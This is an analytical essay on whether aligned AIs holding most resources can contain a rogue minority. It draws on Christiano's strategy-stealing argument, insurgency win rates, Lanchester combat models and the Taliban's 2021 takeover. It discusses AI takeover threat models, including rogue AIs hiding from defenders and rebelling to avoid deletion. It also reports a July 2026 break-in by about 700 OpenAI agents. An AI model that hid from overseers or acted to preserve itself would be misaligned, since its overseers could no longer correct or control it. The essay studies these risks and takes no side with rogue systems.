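# When small rogue actors defeat resource-rich majorities, with lessons for AI defense

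## The claim that a well-resourced majority of AIs can contain a few rogue ones

An AI system is aligned when it does what its legitimate overseers intend, and misaligned when it pursues something else. No known method guarantees alignment, so a few systems could turn out misaligned even if most do not. A common view is that if aligned AIs hold most of the computing power, money and legal authority, they can stop the misaligned ones, roughly as police stop criminals. The strong form of this view, the containment claim, is that aligned AIs with most of the resources can reliably stop a misaligned minority from doing catastrophic harm or taking control.

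A rogue actor is a person, group or AI system that pursues its aims against the rules and interests of those who hold most of the resources. Guerrilla armies, terrorist cells and crews of hackers fit that description, as do the roughly 700 OpenAI agents that in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The outcomes of such contests are evidence about whether a well-resourced majority of AIs can contain a few rogue ones, though the strength of that evidence depends on the reasons given for the claim.

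### The everyday argument

The idea is at least as old as OpenAI. When the company's founders announced that they would share their work with everyone, an interviewer named Levy asked whether that would empower a "Dr. Evil". The Future of Life Institute's *Should AI be open* quotes Sam Altman's reply that most humans are good and "the collective force of humanity can contain the ...". Altman thought it far more likely that many AIs would work to stop the occasional bad actor than that one AI would become a billion times more powerful than anything else.

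A fuller version of the argument includes markets and governments. If a shipping company gave up shipping and tried to seize the state, its rivals would take its customers, and it would face an army and a police force that had prepared for such attempts and started with more weapons. A misaligned AI that tried the same thing would face every AI-run firm with property to protect and every government with its own AIs. These defenders would not need to be especially well aligned, as long as they had something to lose from disorder.

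Mutual surveillance also helps contain rogue AIs. If an owner sets several AIs to watch one another and rewards whichever reports a plot, a plotter has to win over all the others before it acts. This is usually hard among humans, because getting many separate actors to act together takes time and effort and means giving up other opportunities. It may be easier among AIs, since two copies of one model may have exactly the same goals and could then conspire with almost no time or effort. An owner could respond by removing every copy of a model once one misbehaves, but someone still has to catch the first one.

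### Christiano's argument and the theorem behind it

*The strategy-stealing assumption*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), contains the most exact version of this claim. Suppose that misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and that humans with aligned AI control the other 99%. The misaligned AI follows whatever plan will gain it the most "flexible influence", meaning influence that serves many different goals. The majority can split into 99 groups with 1% of the resources each, and every group can follow the same plan as the rogue. Since all 100 competitors then have equal resources and methods, the rogue should expect about 1% of the eventual influence, and the 99 aligned groups together about 99%. Christiano adds that in practice the majority could do better, for instance by coordinating to shut the misaligned system down.

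The argument depends on the words "the same plan". Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. The name comes from game theory. In certain symmetric board games where an extra move never hurts, the second player cannot have a guaranteed win, because the first player could make any move and then adopt the second player's strategy. Christiano is assuming only that an equally good plan exists, not recommending that humans imitate the AI.

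Christiano relies on a result that Jessica Taylor proved in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In her game, each of n players chooses an action and receives a share. The shares are never negative, always add up to 1, and may also depend on an unknown fact about the world. The game is symmetric, which means that only a player's actions matter and not the player's identity. The result applies to a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1. If the coalition knows its rivals' policy, it has a policy that secures at least (k − 1)/k of the shares in expectation, whatever the unknown fact is. Christiano's 99% is the case where k is 100.

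The proof again splits the majority, this time into k − 1 groups, each as large as the minority. Every group draws its actions independently from the same probability distribution that the minority uses. By symmetry, these groups and the minority all have the same expected share. Since the shares sum to 1, the minority's expected share is at most 1/k.

This guarantees the majority roughly its proportion of the prize, and sometimes a good deal less. A counterexample from a reply to Taylor's post is a game in which five people each choose red or blue. Everyone who chose the more popular color pays a dollar, and those who chose the other color split the money. Two of the players agree to choose different colors. If the remaining three all pick blue, the pair collects four dollars and pays one. If the three split two and one, the pair collects $1.50 and pays a dollar. The trio loses either way,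 despite having 60% of the players, because it can't be divided evenly into groups of the minority's size and one member is left over. The remainder matters much less against a small minority. When the rogue has 3% of the players, the theorem still guarantees the majority 32/33 of the shares, just under 97%. The theorem therefore best supports the containment claim when the rogue minority is small, which is the case the claim's defenders have in mind.

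A majority does far better in some other games. In one that Taylor constructs, players choose from a long list of actions and share the prize only if they picked the most popular one. A majority that secretly agrees on a randomly chosen action takes nearly the whole prize. But this plan depends on secrecy, and Taylor observes that a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. The splitting plan is less vulnerable to spying because no group within the majority needs more coordination than the minority has.

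She also points out a gap between the game and the real world. How an actor should gain resources depends on its circumstances, so a "strategy" has to mean a way of turning one's own circumstances into resources. She leaves open how anyone would observe a rival's behavior, extract such a strategy from it and apply it elsewhere.

People who cite the assumption as a theorem about AI claim more than Christiano did. His post lists eleven ways it might fail. When Wei Dai, a frequent critic of his work, suggested in the comments that it was less an assumption than a goal to work toward, Christiano replied that he had meant something one could assume for the sake of argument, and that he would welcome a separate name for the goal of making it true.

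### What has to be true for the numbers to decide

The inference from "1% of the resources" to "1% of the influence" depends on at least four premises: the two sides get similar results from each unit of resources, the majority knows it has an opponent, the majority is free to use the opponent's methods, and no single blow can end the contest before the majority's greater resources can decide it.

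In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Yoshua Bengio agrees that a large and diverse set of safe AIs should help to counter a rogue one, if they are of comparable intelligence. He worries most about an algorithmic improvement that yields a sudden jump in capability when scaled up with the computing power already in use. Whoever holds the resulting system would then be ahead of everyone else, and the number of AIs on each side would be a poor guide to who would win. He would not trust good AIs alone to be a "silver bullet".

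Wei Dai objects to the same premise without assuming a sudden jump. An AI that defers to its users will also defer to their mistakes. If users fail to understand a subtle strategy, the majority will have trouble adopting it. Aligned systems will also act more slowly than misaligned ones on the same hardware if only the aligned systems wait for human approval.

The second premise, awareness, is easy to overlook because Taylor's theorem assumes that the majority knows the minority's policy. A real rogue with 1% of the resources has every reason to hide from those who hold the other 99%. Suppose its best plan is a surprise attack. In theory, the majority has a plan that is at least as good, which is to crush the rogue with overwhelming force, but it can't carry out that plan if it doesn't know who the rogue is.

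The argument also takes the 99% share as given, though shares can change. In the same exchange with Wei Dai, Christiano worried about people handing their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. In a group with a committed minority, some members hold their position whatever the others do, while the others can be swayed. Such a minority may not have to defeat the majority if it can gradually recruit them.

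### Byrnes's objections

In a 2022 essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes was pessimistic about defending the world against out-of-control AIs. He restated his position in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), a reply to Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, who had estimated the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Byrnes grants for the sake of argument that there is an easy technical method for controlling AI, but he still thinks a catastrophic takeover is likely.

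His reason is that somebody will build the dangerous kind anyway. People badly want things, such as victory in a war or a fortune, and some will conclude that the best way to get them is to build an AI that badly wants them too. Others will think it unethical to make only servile AIs, or will trust a safeguard that does not work. A few would like AI to replace humanity, and a few just want to see what happens. This means we can't get around the four premises by hoping that nobody will ever put containment to the test, but it is not an objection to any of them.

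Bengio's arithmetic makes the consequence plain. He lets A stand for the statement that within ten years we will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford, B for someone deliberately giving such an AI a catastrophic goal, C for someone making it autonomous and dangerously misaligned through the instructions they give it, and D for existing defenses protecting us all the same. The risk is then approximately

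P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

If Byrnes is right about people, the term in square brackets is close to 1. Once the technology is cheap, the result depends almost entirely on D, which is roughly the containment claim.

Byrnes thinks the outcome then depends on the offense-defense balance and regulation, among other things, and says reasonable people may disagree. His reasons for concern also include competition and failures of coordination, which bear on the third premise, freedom to use the same methods. The 99 groups in Christiano's argument act like copies of one purposeful agent, but actual majorities consist of companies and governments that compete with each other, obey different laws and dislike paying for protection that their rivals will get for free. Regulation could help by keeping dangerous systems away from careless people, but it could also restrict the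 defenders.

The offense-defense balance is how much a defender must spend to cancel a given amount spent on attack, and it matters mainly for the fourth premise. If it takes two dollars to cancel a dollar of attack, a 99-to-1 advantage in resources is ample. If it takes two hundred, the majority loses even when it spends everything it has, and majorities never spend everything. If the majority devotes 2% of its resources to defense, and a rogue with 1% of all resources devotes everything to attack, the majority's effective advantage is only about two to one. The balance is probably the most important number in this debate, and nobody has a good estimate of it for advanced AI.

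There are some methods the majority would not want even if it were free to use them. An AI indifferent to human life can threaten to release a pathogen, but humans gain little from being able to make the same threat. In a small game that illustrates this, players A and B compete for a prize that at most one of them can win. B values winning at 3 and every other outcome at 0. A values winning at 3 and ruin for both at 0, but it values a win by B at 2 because something worth having would remain. A moves first and can concede, pass, or press a button that gives it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both. If A passes, B gets the same three options. If B also passes, a coin flip decides the winner.

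When B's turn comes, it will press, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is more than the 1.5 it expects from the coin. A can foresee this, so passing is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A, while pressing is worth 1.8 and conceding is worth 2. A therefore concedes, although it had every move that B had and could use them first. Taylor's theorem does not cover this game, because it requires the shares to add up to a fixed total and here the players can destroy the prize. Much of what people fear from a rogue AI also involves a player that can destroy the prize.

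### What a rogue may achieve, and what "reliably" asks

People who argue about containment often conflate three outcomes. A rogue survives if the majority fails to eliminate it or shut it down. It does serious damage if it inflicts losses that the majority would have sacrificed a lot to avoid. It prevails if it takes control or forces the majority to give up what is in dispute. A suicide bomber can do serious damage without surviving, and a rebel group can survive in the hills for decades without doing much damage.

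The containment claim fails if rogue AIs take control or cause catastrophic damage, but not if they merely survive. Christiano's strategy-stealing argument addresses control but hardly addresses damage, because it is about shares of long-run influence. A rogue AI could kill a hundred million people and end up with its 1% share or nothing, and both outcomes would be consistent with his argument. Using the argument to claim that a few rogue AIs would be harmless confuses control with damage.

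Defenders must also contain rogue AIs "reliably", which is a high bar when one successful attack would be a catastrophe. If they stop 99% of attempts, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. To have a 95% chance of stopping all hundred, they need to stop each one with a probability of about 99.95%. A 99% success rate against burglary would be excellent for a police force, because a society can absorb the burglaries that succeed. Real attempts are not independent. Defenders learn from the attacks they survive, which improves their odds, but a weakness that all the defenders share lets many attacks through together.

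The number of rebellions matters as much as each one's chance of success, and there may be many. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* lists reasons why an AI might rebel even when it is unlikely to succeed. If it expects its developers to delete it, it has almost nothing to lose by trying. It may want something short of world takeover, or it may misjudge its position. The essay cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who notes that a model may have to act at the first opportunity if it knows its makers will replace it within months. This is less worrying than it first seems because clumsy early attempts would also warn defenders, though people may ignore the warnings.

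### Five questions for the historical cases

A guerrilla war and a network intrusion seem to have little in common. To compare them, and to learn anything about AI from either, we have to ask the same questions about both.

- What was the resource ratio? Totals can mislead, so it helps to know what each side actually committed to the fight as well as what it owned.
- How long was the detection lag, the time between the rogue actor's first hostile act and the defender's recognition of it? The cybersecurity industry measures this as dwell time, meaning how long an intruder is present before anyone discovers it. Recognition alone stops nothing, so the response lag counts too: the time from recognition to the moment the defender's action takes effect.
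- What did coordination cost each side? Small groups often find it cheap, but a rogue actor that must recruit, hide and communicate under surveillance can pay dearly for it.
- Who moved first, and what did that gain? First-mover advantage is what an actor gets from choosing the time, place and method of the opening move. It may decide a contest, or it may fade within days as the richer side recovers.
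- Did the rogue actor survive, do serious damage or prevail? More than one may apply, and the answer can change with the date at which one stops the clock.

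## How often the weaker side has won wars and insurgencies

Political scientists have counted the results of several hundred wars between very unequal sides. The stronger side has won most of these wars since 1800, but it won a much smaller share in the twentieth century. Since the First World War, governments have defeated fewer than half of the guerrilla movements they fought. These counts are the closest available base rate for the containment claim, but they depend on how researchers define the weaker side, which conflicts they include, and how they treat draws.

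### Three counts

*How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) found that the weaker side won nearly 30% of wars fought between 1800 and 1998 in which its opponent was at least ten times as powerful. The paper measured power by multiplying a country's population by the size of its armed forces. It then halved the stronger side's figure, because strong states have commitments elsewhere, and included a war only if the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's. On this measure, the United States had about fifty times North Vietnam's power in 1965, even after the halving.

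Weak sides also won more often over time. In the list of cases at the end of the article, the weak side won about one in eight of the wars that began before 1850 and about one in five of those that began between 1850 and 1899. To average near 30% overall, it must have won more than 40% of those that began after 1900.

The count of weak-side victories includes some wars that the weaker side did not win, because stalemates and unfinished wars count as losses for the strong side. It also includes some wins by the better-equipped side, because strength is measured by population and soldiers, without regard to wealth or technology. The list records the Second Opium War, which Britain and France won, as a loss for the strong side, so the strong side must have been China. It treats Japan's victory over China in 1895 the same way. If anything, these two cases support the view that superior means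 decide wars.

*Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson, 2009) avoids this problem by studying only insurgencies, in which the weak side is a nonstate group fighting an established authority. It covers 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. Each had to cause at least 1,000 battle deaths, with at least 100 casualties on each side, and the rebels had to fight as guerrillas, meaning that small groups made hit-and-run attacks and also tried to win over some of the population. A war counts as a government win if the government destroys the insurgency or ends the war without political concessions, and as a loss if it gives in to all or nearly all of the rebels' demands. Anything in between counts as a draw, such as Colombia's settlement with M-19, which disarmed in return for becoming a political party.

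Great powers won 81% of these wars before the First World War and 40% after it. Other states' win rate fell similarly, from 80% to 33%. So the decline isn't just due to empires losing their colonies or weak new states forming.

The third count is RAND's *How Insurgencies End* (2010), which Ben Connable and Martin Libicki wrote for the US Marine Corps' intelligence arm. It covers 89 insurgencies, starting with Mao's in China. The blog Feral Jundi reproduces the tally: 28 government wins, 26 insurgent wins, 19 mixed results and 16 ongoing wars. Of the 73 finished wars, governments won 38%, which is close to Lyall and Wilson's figures for the same era, and insurgents won 36% outright. Governments failed in 62% of the finished wars if mixed results count as defeats, but they won slightly more often than they lost if mixed results are excluded.

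All three counts leave out rebellions that killed fewer than a thousand people, such as a plot by a dozen conspirators whom the police arrest in the first week. The rates therefore describe how often the weak side wins once it has survived long enough to fight a war, and its chances at the outset are presumably much worse. Another omission probably lowers the weak side's success rate in RAND's data. Fabius Maximus' *A look at the history of victories over insurgents* (2010), a blog post about the study, notes that Libicki removed 51 conflicts from an earlier list because they were coups or spontaneous uprisings. Coups are among the fastest ways for a small group to take over a state, so their outcomes matter to anyone worried about a sudden seizure of power by AI.

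### Why strong states began to lose more often

The oldest of the main explanations is Andrew Mack's argument, in "Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars" (1975), that the weak side is more motivated because only its survival is at stake. As the war drags on, voters or rival elites in the strong country lose patience and force its leaders to stop. A large advantage in power makes this more likely, because the safer a country is, the less it cares about winning.

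Arreguín-Toft accepts that impatience at home can end a war, as he says it did for the United States in Vietnam. But he argues that a country's power is a poor guide to how much it cares about winning. Britain fought two tiny Boer republics because it had convinced itself that the route to India depended on them, and American leaders came to see South Vietnam as a test of their credibility everywhere. Mack's theory also has trouble explaining why the weak side's win rate has changed over time. If a given power gap always produces the same gap in motivation, that rate should stay the same.

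His own explanation is that strong states lose when their strategy doesn't match their opponent's. A direct strategy attacks the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect one attacks the enemy's will to fight, as guerrillas do by wearing soldiers down and strong states do by bombing or terrorizing civilians. When both sides used the same approach, the strong side kept its advantage and won 76% of the wars. When the approaches differed, the weak side won 63%. The mismatched wars also lasted longer, 4.9 years on average against 2.7, which gave the strong side more time to lose patience.

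The difference is large, but mismatches were too rare to explain much of the trend. They made up about 6% of wars before 1850 and 22% of those after 1950. At the win rates just given, that change would have raised the weak side's success rate from about 26% to about 33%. It actually rose from roughly 12% to more than 40% for the twentieth century as a whole, so something else must have changed too.

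Lyall and Wilson also object that the sample mixes conventional wars, urban revolts and guerrilla wars, which may have different causes of victory, and that the ten-to-one threshold seems arbitrary. Long wars are also hard to reduce to one strategy. Arreguín-Toft himself finds four contests within the Vietnam War, of which the United States won two, and he has to average them. A researcher who does this already knows who won the war, which could bias the result. Finally, Arreguín-Toft's comparison of percentages can't rule out that another feature of the combatants, such as their type of government, determined both the strategy and the outcome.

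Lyall and Wilson attribute states' declining success against insurgents to mechanization. Nineteenth-century armies took much of their food and fodder from the people around them, often by force, and so learned the local languages, feuds and power structures. They were frequently brutal, but they knew whom to bribe and whom to punish. After 1917 armies reorganized around tanks, trucks and aircraft. These need fuel and spare parts from home, so the soldiers live on large bases at the end of long supply lines and see less of the population. Because they can no longer tell insurgents from bystanders, they punish both, and the bystanders join the insurgents for protection.

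There is fairly good statistical evidence that governments with more mechanized armies are less likely to win. Among wars after 1917, going from the least to the most mechanized quarter of armies cuts a government's estimated chance of winning by half, though the 95% interval is wide, from 7% to 89%. The researchers measured mechanization a year before each war, so the war itself can't have caused it. They also found that governments that used more than 25 helicopters won 4 of 32 wars, while the others won 41 of 103. This result is more striking but less convincing, because a government might send for helicopters when a war is already hard.

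They also compared two American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 4th Infantry Division had one armored vehicle for every ten soldiers, while the 101st Air Assault Division had one vehicle, usually an unarmored Humvee, for every 68. The 101st sent out 200 to 250 patrols a day, mostly on foot. The task force that included the 4th had 75% more soldiers but averaged 169 patrols a day, mostly in vehicles. One soldier in the 101st said it was "impossible to conduct 'eye/hand' contact at 20-30 miles an hour". The 101st learned more and did better, but the 4th's area included Saddam Hussein's birthplace. They call the comparison suggestive because the evidence from soldiers consists of 25 responses and one of the researchers had been a division's chief of plans in Iraq.

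Another of their results is more relevant to the containment claim. States with a larger share of the world's military and economic power were more likely to defeat insurgents before the First World War, but there is no such relationship in the data afterward. Insurgents still did much better when foreign states gave them aid and a refuge across the border, and governments still did much worse when they were foreign occupiers.

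RAND also found that insurgents with a state sponsor won twice as often as they lost, while those whose sponsor withdrew lost four times as often as they won. This suggests that some weak sides were stronger than they looked, since a sponsor's resources should be counted with theirs. Connable and Libicki warn that these are correlations, and a sponsor may abandon a movement because it is losing.

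Arreguín-Toft thinks delay favors the weak, but RAND found that governments' chances improve slightly the longer an insurgency goes on, with the median insurgency lasting ten years. The most likely reason for this apparent disagreement is that many of the strong sides Arreguín-Toft studied were fighting abroad and could withdraw, while a government fighting in its own country doesn't have that option. Sri Lanka's government, for example, eventually beat the Tamil Tigers after decades of war.

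### Why numbers stop deciding when one side hides

In all of these explanations, the strong side has resources it can't use. Two simple models make this precise for the case where that side can't find its enemy. The first, which the engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916, describes open battle. Kress (2020) reviews it and later models based on it in *Lanchester Models for Irregular Warfare*.

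Let G be the number of government soldiers and I the number of insurgents. Everyone can see everyone else and takes aimed shots. Each insurgent puts a soldiers out of action per day, and each soldier puts b insurgents out of action per day:

dG/dt = −aI

dI/dt = −bG

Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives bG dG = aI dI. Integrating both sides shows that bG² − aI² stays constant throughout the battle. The government wins if bG² is greater than aI² at the start.

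Open battle favors the majority about as much as any contest can. Under Lanchester's square law, a force's strength is its fighters' individual effectiveness multiplied by the square of their number, because a larger force both fires more shots and gives the enemy more targets to get through. If the government has 99 times as many fighters, each insurgent has to be 99², or 9,801, times as effective as a soldier to break even.

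S. J. Deitchman changed one of the equations in *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare* (1962). His insurgents are hidden, in an ambush or among civilians, and they still take aimed shots at soldiers who stand in plain view. The soldiers can only fire into the area where they think the insurgents are. How many they hit depends on how many are there to be hit, so I appears in the second equation as well:

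dG/dt = −aI

dI/dt = −bGI

Here b is the chance per day that one soldier's fire hits any particular insurgent. Dividing again gives dG/dI = a/(bG), or bG dG = a dI. Integrating, bG²/2 − aI stays constant. The two sides wipe each other out if it starts at zero, so the break-even condition is

bG²/2 = aI.

Suppose there are 1,000 insurgents, a is 0.01 and b is 0.000001. The government then needs √(2 × 0.01 × 1,000 / 0.000001) soldiers, which is about 4,500. If the insurgents spread out or hide better, so that b is ten times smaller, the government needs about 14,000.

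At the start of the first example, a soldier hits 0.001 insurgents a day, a tenth of the rate at which an insurgent hits soldiers. If the soldiers used aimed fire and their rate stayed constant, the square law would require about 3,200 of them. The number rises by a factor of √2, to 4,500, because targets get scarcer as insurgents die. The increase to 14,000 comes entirely from the harder search.

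The model also implies that the government needs a larger numerical advantage to defeat a smaller hidden group. Against 1,000 insurgents, it needs a ratio of about 4.5 to 1. Against ten, with a and b unchanged, it needs about 450 soldiers, a ratio of 45 to 1. A rich majority could easily field 450 soldiers, provided it knew where to send them and did not need them for anything else.

Eliminating the last insurgents is also slow. If the government starts the first example with 10,000 soldiers, it wins, losing only about 1,060 of them, but the number of insurgents halves only about every 75 days, however few remain. Reducing them to a single survivor takes about two years. This delay matters most against a rogue that can copy itself, since one survivor may be enough to start again.

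Finding even a few of the insurgents helps. Kress describes an extension, which he developed with Niall MacKay, in which the government can see some fraction of its targets. To make up for the insurgents' concealment, the government has to double its kill rate if it sees none of them, raise it by about 65% if it sees a tenth, and raise it by less than 25% if it sees half. In this model, though, a given percentage increase in the kill rate helps more than the same increase in information, so the best use of a budget depends on what each costs.

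### What the equations leave out

Deitchman's model leaves out recruitment, but careless fire can create new insurgents. Kress and MacKay (2025), in *Modeling Civilian and Militant Casualties in Asymmetric Wars*, model a state that aims a fraction β of its fire accurately and scatters the rest over the whole population. If militants are a small part of that population, killing all of them also kills about (1 − β)/β civilians per militant. With β at one third, Kress and MacKay's rough guess for the war in Gaza, that is about two civilians per militant. Their model doesn't include recruitment either, but if every second civilian death produced one new militant, the state could win every engagement without shrinking the movement.

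The equations also leave out political will and chance. In them, a side fights until nobody is left, whereas real governments give up long before that. According to Arreguín-Toft, American forces had defeated North Vietnam militarily by 1969, yet the United States withdrew four years later. The equations treat intelligence as a fixed number, although informers come forward or fall silent depending on who seems to be in control. *Lanchester Models of Guerrilla Engagements* (1968), which added morale and supporting weapons to Deitchman's model, explicitly warns that such theories can't predict how an insurgency will end.

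*Lanchester Theory and the Fate of Armed Revolts* (Atkinson, Gutfraind and Kress, 2011) replaces the two armies of earlier models with a divided population. It assumes that each side draws its strength from the people it controls and fights better where they support it. Under these assumptions, the initial sizes of the two forces don't affect who wins. Suppose a fraction S of the population supports the government, and let r be the rebels' effectiveness at retaking their own supporters' territory, divided by the government's effectiveness at conquering it. The government wins only if r is less than S/(1 − S). With 60% support, it wins if r is below 1.5. If r is higher, it can at best reach a stalemate, however well it defends its own regions.

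Atkinson and colleagues had no reliable data to test this, but they did apply it to wars then under way. In June 2011 they thought a long stalemate was the most likely result in Libya, where NATO was bombing in support of the rebels. Tripoli fell to the rebels that August. The researchers had allowed for a rebel victory if the foreign intervention helped to attack the regions that supported the regime, so the outcome doesn't contradict their model, but a forecast that depends on such conditions is of little use in advance.

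In Atkinson and colleagues' model, stalemates are also stable only if people stay loyal to one side whatever happens. If people instead drift toward whichever side controls more of the country, a small shift in either direction grows until one side holds everything.

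## The Taliban and the fall of the Afghan Republic, 2001 to 2021

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States invaded Afghanistan and overthrew the Taliban, the Islamist movement that had sheltered al-Qaeda. Many local commanders changed sides once the Taliban seemed likely to lose. The United States and its allies then built a republic and defended it for twenty years. In the summer of 2021, as the last American troops were leaving, the Taliban took the country back in about four months. Many of the republic's commanders also gave up once their side seemed likely to lose.

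### What each side had

Congress created the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) to audit the American effort. SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025) puts US spending up to August 2021 at $763 billion on fighting and $144.7 billion on reconstruction, including nearly $90 billion for the Afghan army, air force and police. According to SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), those forces received over 600,000 weapons, 300 aircraft and 80,000 vehicles. The *Final Report* gives a lower figure for weapons, 427,300, and SIGAR had complained for years that nobody kept complete records of them.

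The government's advantage in soldiers was much smaller. SpaceWar's *How do the Afghan forces and the Taliban compare* cites an estimate by UN monitors that the Taliban had between 55,000 and 85,000 fighters. The government's forces officially had 307,000 people, but only about 180,000 of them were combat troops available on a given day, so the government outnumbered the Taliban by between two and a little over three to one.

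Even that may be too generous, because some of the troops were "ghost soldiers", names on the payroll whose wages their commanders pocketed. Khalid Payenda, the republic's last finance minister, thought only 40,000 to 50,000 troops were really available, which would mean the Taliban outnumbered them. Other former officials told SIGAR that a computerized payroll had largely ended the problem in the army. SIGAR audited 175,195 of the payroll's records and found about 8,100 duplicate or invalid identity numbers, under 5% of the total, though such a check can't catch a real soldier who has deserted. The official figure was certainly too high, though Payenda's may be too low. On August 14, 2021, the day before Kabul fell, the payroll system still showed 93.5% of about 113,000 police as present for duty.

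### How the Taliban lasted twenty years

The Taliban had a sanctuary, a place where a rogue actor can rest, train and plan beyond its enemy's reach. Jonathan Schroden's *Lessons from the Collapse of Afghanistan's Security Forces* (2021) identifies Pakistan as their most important foreign supporter. Pakistan sheltered and advised Taliban leaders and helped them recruit, train and deploy fighters. No matter how many insurgents the Americans killed inside Afghanistan, the organization that replaced them was mostly safe across the border.

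The Taliban knew Afghanistan's people and terrain better than the foreign coalition did. They recruited through personal contacts, and their fighters usually served alongside brothers and cousins. The coalition depended on local allies who had their own feuds. The British general Nick Carter said a governor of Kandahar had the coalition attack people he wanted to get rid of: "He claimed they were all Taliban ..." Carter thought this drove people into the insurgency.

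The Taliban were also cheap to run. The republic's forces needed $5 billion to $6 billion a year, and the United States paid about three quarters of it. The Taliban relied on volunteers who fought for their religion rather than a salary, and they had no aircraft fleet to maintain.

Finally, the United States kept announcing that it would leave. When Barack Obama sent more troops in 2009, he said that they would start coming home in mid-2011. He later promised to end the combat mission in 2014 and to keep only an embassy-based force by the end of 2016. Donald Trump's agreement with the Taliban, signed in Doha in February 2020, set a deadline of 14 months for withdrawal. John Allen, a former commander of the coalition, said that "we went from an end-state to an end date". The United States could have afforded to stay, and its generals wanted to keep a few thousand troops there. But it had less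 at stake than the Taliban did, as Andrew Mack's theory of small wars would predict.

As withdrawal dates passed and some American troops remained, President Ashraf Ghani's government concluded that the Americans would never really leave, so it lost more than a year it could have used to prepare.

### What it cost the richer side to act together

The coalition had 51 partners at its peak. Each country kept its own chain of command and restricted where its troops could serve and what they could do, under rules known as caveats. In late 2011, Kabul had a 215% surplus of police trainers, while the more dangerous east was 64% short. An American general, Benjamin Freakley, compared working with NATO to "playing football with everyone running a different play".

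Coalition commanders and advisers also left before they had learned much. The coalition had 18 commanders in twenty years, and most advisers stayed for a year or less. Eight National Guard units took turns training the Afghan army between 2003 and 2009, each with its own ideas about how to do it.

The Afghan army could not run without foreign contractors. Afghan mechanics could do most of the work on their Soviet-designed Mi-17 helicopters, and American advisers expected them to manage alone by 2019. Then the Pentagon began replacing the Mi-17s with American Black Hawks, partly because of Russia's annexation of Crimea, and the expected date for a self-sufficient air force slipped to at least 2030. Former ministers and generals told SIGAR that they didn't know what was in their depots because contractors also controlled the inventory software.

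Ghani made matters worse. Several of his former officials say he feared a coup, and by 2021 he had replaced nearly all the army's corps commanders and more than half of the district police chiefs. He also gave little help to the northern militias that had fought the Taliban in the 1990s. His national security adviser, Hamdullah Mohib, said heavily arming them could have led to civil war. Mohib may have been right, but this meant the government had to protect itself from its own side while fighting the Taliban.

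The Taliban's plan needed less coordination. According to Schroden, they attacked everywhere at once, laid siege where they met resistance and advanced where they didn't. A local group could follow those rules without waiting for orders.

### The collapse

The government was slow to recognize that its own army was failing. Detection lag in the usual sense hardly mattered in this war, since everyone knew who the enemy was. In late 2020, American and Afghan security leaders advised Ghani to pull his troops back from scattered checkpoints to positions they could defend. He refused, fearing that his government would look weak. On May 1, 2021, the United States began its final withdrawal and the Taliban stepped up their attacks across the country. By mid-July they controlled 216 of Afghanistan's 407 districts, up from 77 in mid-April. Ghani didn't announce a national security strategy until July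 26, twelve weeks after the withdrawal began.

The Taliban also chose where to strike. Afghan commanders expected Helmand, in the south, to fall first and sent reinforcements there, so the early offensive in the north surprised them. The government's best troops, the commandos, spent June rushing from one lost district to the next. The air force lost three quarters of its contract mechanics between April and June, and the share of its Black Hawks fit to fly fell from 77% to 39%.

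The Taliban took many places by negotiation. Once they had cut the road to an outpost, members of their "Invitation and Guidance Committees" phoned its commander, and village elders came to the gate. They offered the men their lives, and sometimes money for the journey home, in return for their weapons. In Laghman province, seven outposts surrendered in May after such talks, and at least 120 soldiers and police left safely. An elder who took part had correctly told them that no reinforcements were coming. The Taliban often filmed these surrenders and posted the videos online.

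The provincial capitals fell in August. Zaranj was the first, on August 6, after its defenders fled to Iran, and Sheberghan fell the next day. By August 8 the Taliban also held Sar-e-Pul, Taloqan and Kunduz, where government forces had fought for weeks and some had run out of bread. On August 9 they took Aybak without a shot after a local militia leader changed sides. By August 10 they also had Farah and Pul-i-Khumri, and the finance minister had left the country. On August 11 they overran an army corps at Kunduz airport and freed nearly 2,000 inmates from Kandahar's prison.

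On August 12 the governor of Ghazni gave up his city in exchange for safe passage to government territory, where the government arrested him. Herat, Kandahar and Lashkar Gah fell on August 13 after almost a month of fierce fighting. On August 14 the Taliban captured Mazar-i-Sharif in the north, while elders in Uruzgan and Zabul negotiated the surrender of their provinces. The same day, the army chief presented a plan to revive the broken corps in two weeks and consolidate them over the next four months.

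The Taliban reached Kabul on August 15 and Ghani fled. A squadron commander had arrived the day before with 12 attack helicopters and 17 pilots, ready to defend the city, but he told SIGAR that once Ghani had gone, anyone who could fly an aircraft left the country. Six of the army's seven corps had surrendered or dissolved. The seventh, in Helmand, fought for two more days until it received orders to stop.

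The Taliban had looked beaten in 2002 and had merely survived by 2012, but in 2021 they prevailed.

### Why one surrender led to another

A former Afghan official described to SIGAR how police who hadn't been paid for months would accept the Taliban's offer and leave. Nearby soldiers assumed the police had made a deal, feared being slaughtered, and ran too. Sociologists describe this kind of behavior with threshold models, in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will.

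Suppose that ten commanders each hold a post, and that their thresholds for giving up are

1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9.

The first two will each give up as soon as one other commander has, and the last will give up only when all the others have. No commander will give up before another has, so all ten posts hold.

Now suppose that one of the first two hears that no reinforcements are coming, and his threshold drops from 1 to 0. He gives up, so the commander whose threshold is 1 gives up too, and then the one whose threshold is 2. This continues until all ten have given up, although nine of them are as determined as before. The average threshold has fallen only from 4.6 to 4.5.

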